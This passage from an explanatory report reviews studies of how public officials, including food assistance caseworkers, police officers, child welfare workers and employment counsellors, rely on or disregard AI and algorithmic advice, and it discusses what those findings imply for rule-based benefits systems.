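Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer alone. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are correct, the chatbot makes no difference on easy questions when:

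85.4*p* + 29.7(1 − *p*) = 75, so *p* ≈ 0.81

The chatbot therefore has to be right more than 81 per cent of the time to help with easy questions and, by the same calculation, more than 17 per cent of the time to help with hard ones. These thresholds are rough, because only four of the questions were easy. They also assume that people follow a poor chatbot as readily as a good one, which the study supports. Caseworkers agreed with the suggestions about equally often at every level of accuracy, and their impression of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04).

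The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right. They do not decide applications themselves, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so an official with the rules at hand might do better.

Training may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy and members of the general public did an identification task with advice from an AI system. When the advice was wrong on an easy task, the cadets followed it in 8.3 per cent of cases and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for factors such as experience with AI. However, the cadets may have differed from the public in ways unrelated to their training.

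### When officials trust their own judgement

Other studies found officials much less willing to follow a system. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of discussions between child welfare caseworkers who had algorithmic risk scores. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. Eiermann and colleagues report that the caseworkers did not object to such tools on principle but were unlikely to change a decision to match a score, partly because the tool lacked information about the context.

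Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave 124 Dutch police officers descriptions of up to three crimes. The officers chose between two places to position themselves, with help from a mock AI system that predicted the offender's escape route. They trusted and followed its recommendation more when it matched their professional intuition. The Estonian consultants similarly trusted OTT partly because its predictions usually agreed with theirs.

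These results are compatible with those of the chatbot experiment. The police officers had strong opinions, while the food assistance questions were difficult and covered rules that many caseworkers did not know well. An official who handles the same benefit every day may therefore notice a strange result that a new colleague might accept. Experience can also cause errors, because an official who expects a refusal has little reason to question a refusal from the system.

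### Whether explanations make a difference

In the police experiment, some recommendations came with a simple reason for the chosen location, but these reasons had no effect on how much officers trusted the recommendations. The experiment did not measure whether explanations helped officers reject wrong recommendations.

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) studied counsellors at a public employment service in the EU. The counsellors used a machine-learning model to assess whether people would stay unemployed for a year or more, and could replace its assessment with their own. At three job centres, 77 counsellors saw only the model's assessment and score. At three others, 79 counsellors also saw the six factors that had contributed most. The researchers later checked who had found work, so they could compare the assessments with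 real outcomes.

Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation included a factor that conflicted with their existing beliefs. For example, the model associated a university education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, which many people would find surprising. Wan and colleagues argue that such a factor distracts counsellors from the rest of the case. They assigned whole job centres to each group, and there were only six centres, so other differences between the centres could have affected the results.

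Gosciak and colleagues suggest adding word-for-word quotations from the rules so caseworkers can check an answer themselves. They have not yet tested this, and they warn that checking would take time and motivation.

Officials' opinions of a tool are a poor substitute for such tests. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a language model that helps officials in Colorado write follow-up questions when an unemployment claim lacks information. Eight officials worked on past claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. All eight called it useful, but reviewers who did not know which questionnaires had involved the tool found no overall difference in quality. The tool saved an average of only four seconds per claim.

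The reviewers did prefer the questionnaires that two officials wrote with the tool, and both officials said it often helped them find new topics. Reviewers also preferred the questionnaires officials wrote without the tool during the trial to the ones the agency had originally sent, by 56 per cent to 26 per cent. The officials in the trial had no backlog to clear, so having enough time may have helped them more than the software did.

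### What carries over to rule-based systems

All these experiments used learned models or advice presented as coming from AI. People probably also rely too much on rule-based software, because they do so with automation that involves no AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research in areas such as aviation in which people acted on wrong advice and overlooked problems that the system had not flagged. An official who relies too much on a benefits program could easily miss an exception that nobody programmed into it. The report adds that the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

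The findings about explanations are less likely to carry over, because an official can compare an encoded rule with the statute, while a counsellor cannot look up whether a university education should count against someone. The official may still miss a mistake, like the law students who were willing to certify a faulty Catala program.

Authorities could try having officials who handle objections read the citizen's arguments and evidence, and record the disputed facts and their legal category, before seeing the system's result. If the woman's payslip shows 1,510 euros and the trace shows 1,610, the official knows which step to examine. This would probably work best for facts and routine rules. On the hard questions about food assistance, caseworkers working alone were right only 22 per cent of the time, so for difficult points of law an official would also need the statute and perhaps a legal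 adviser.
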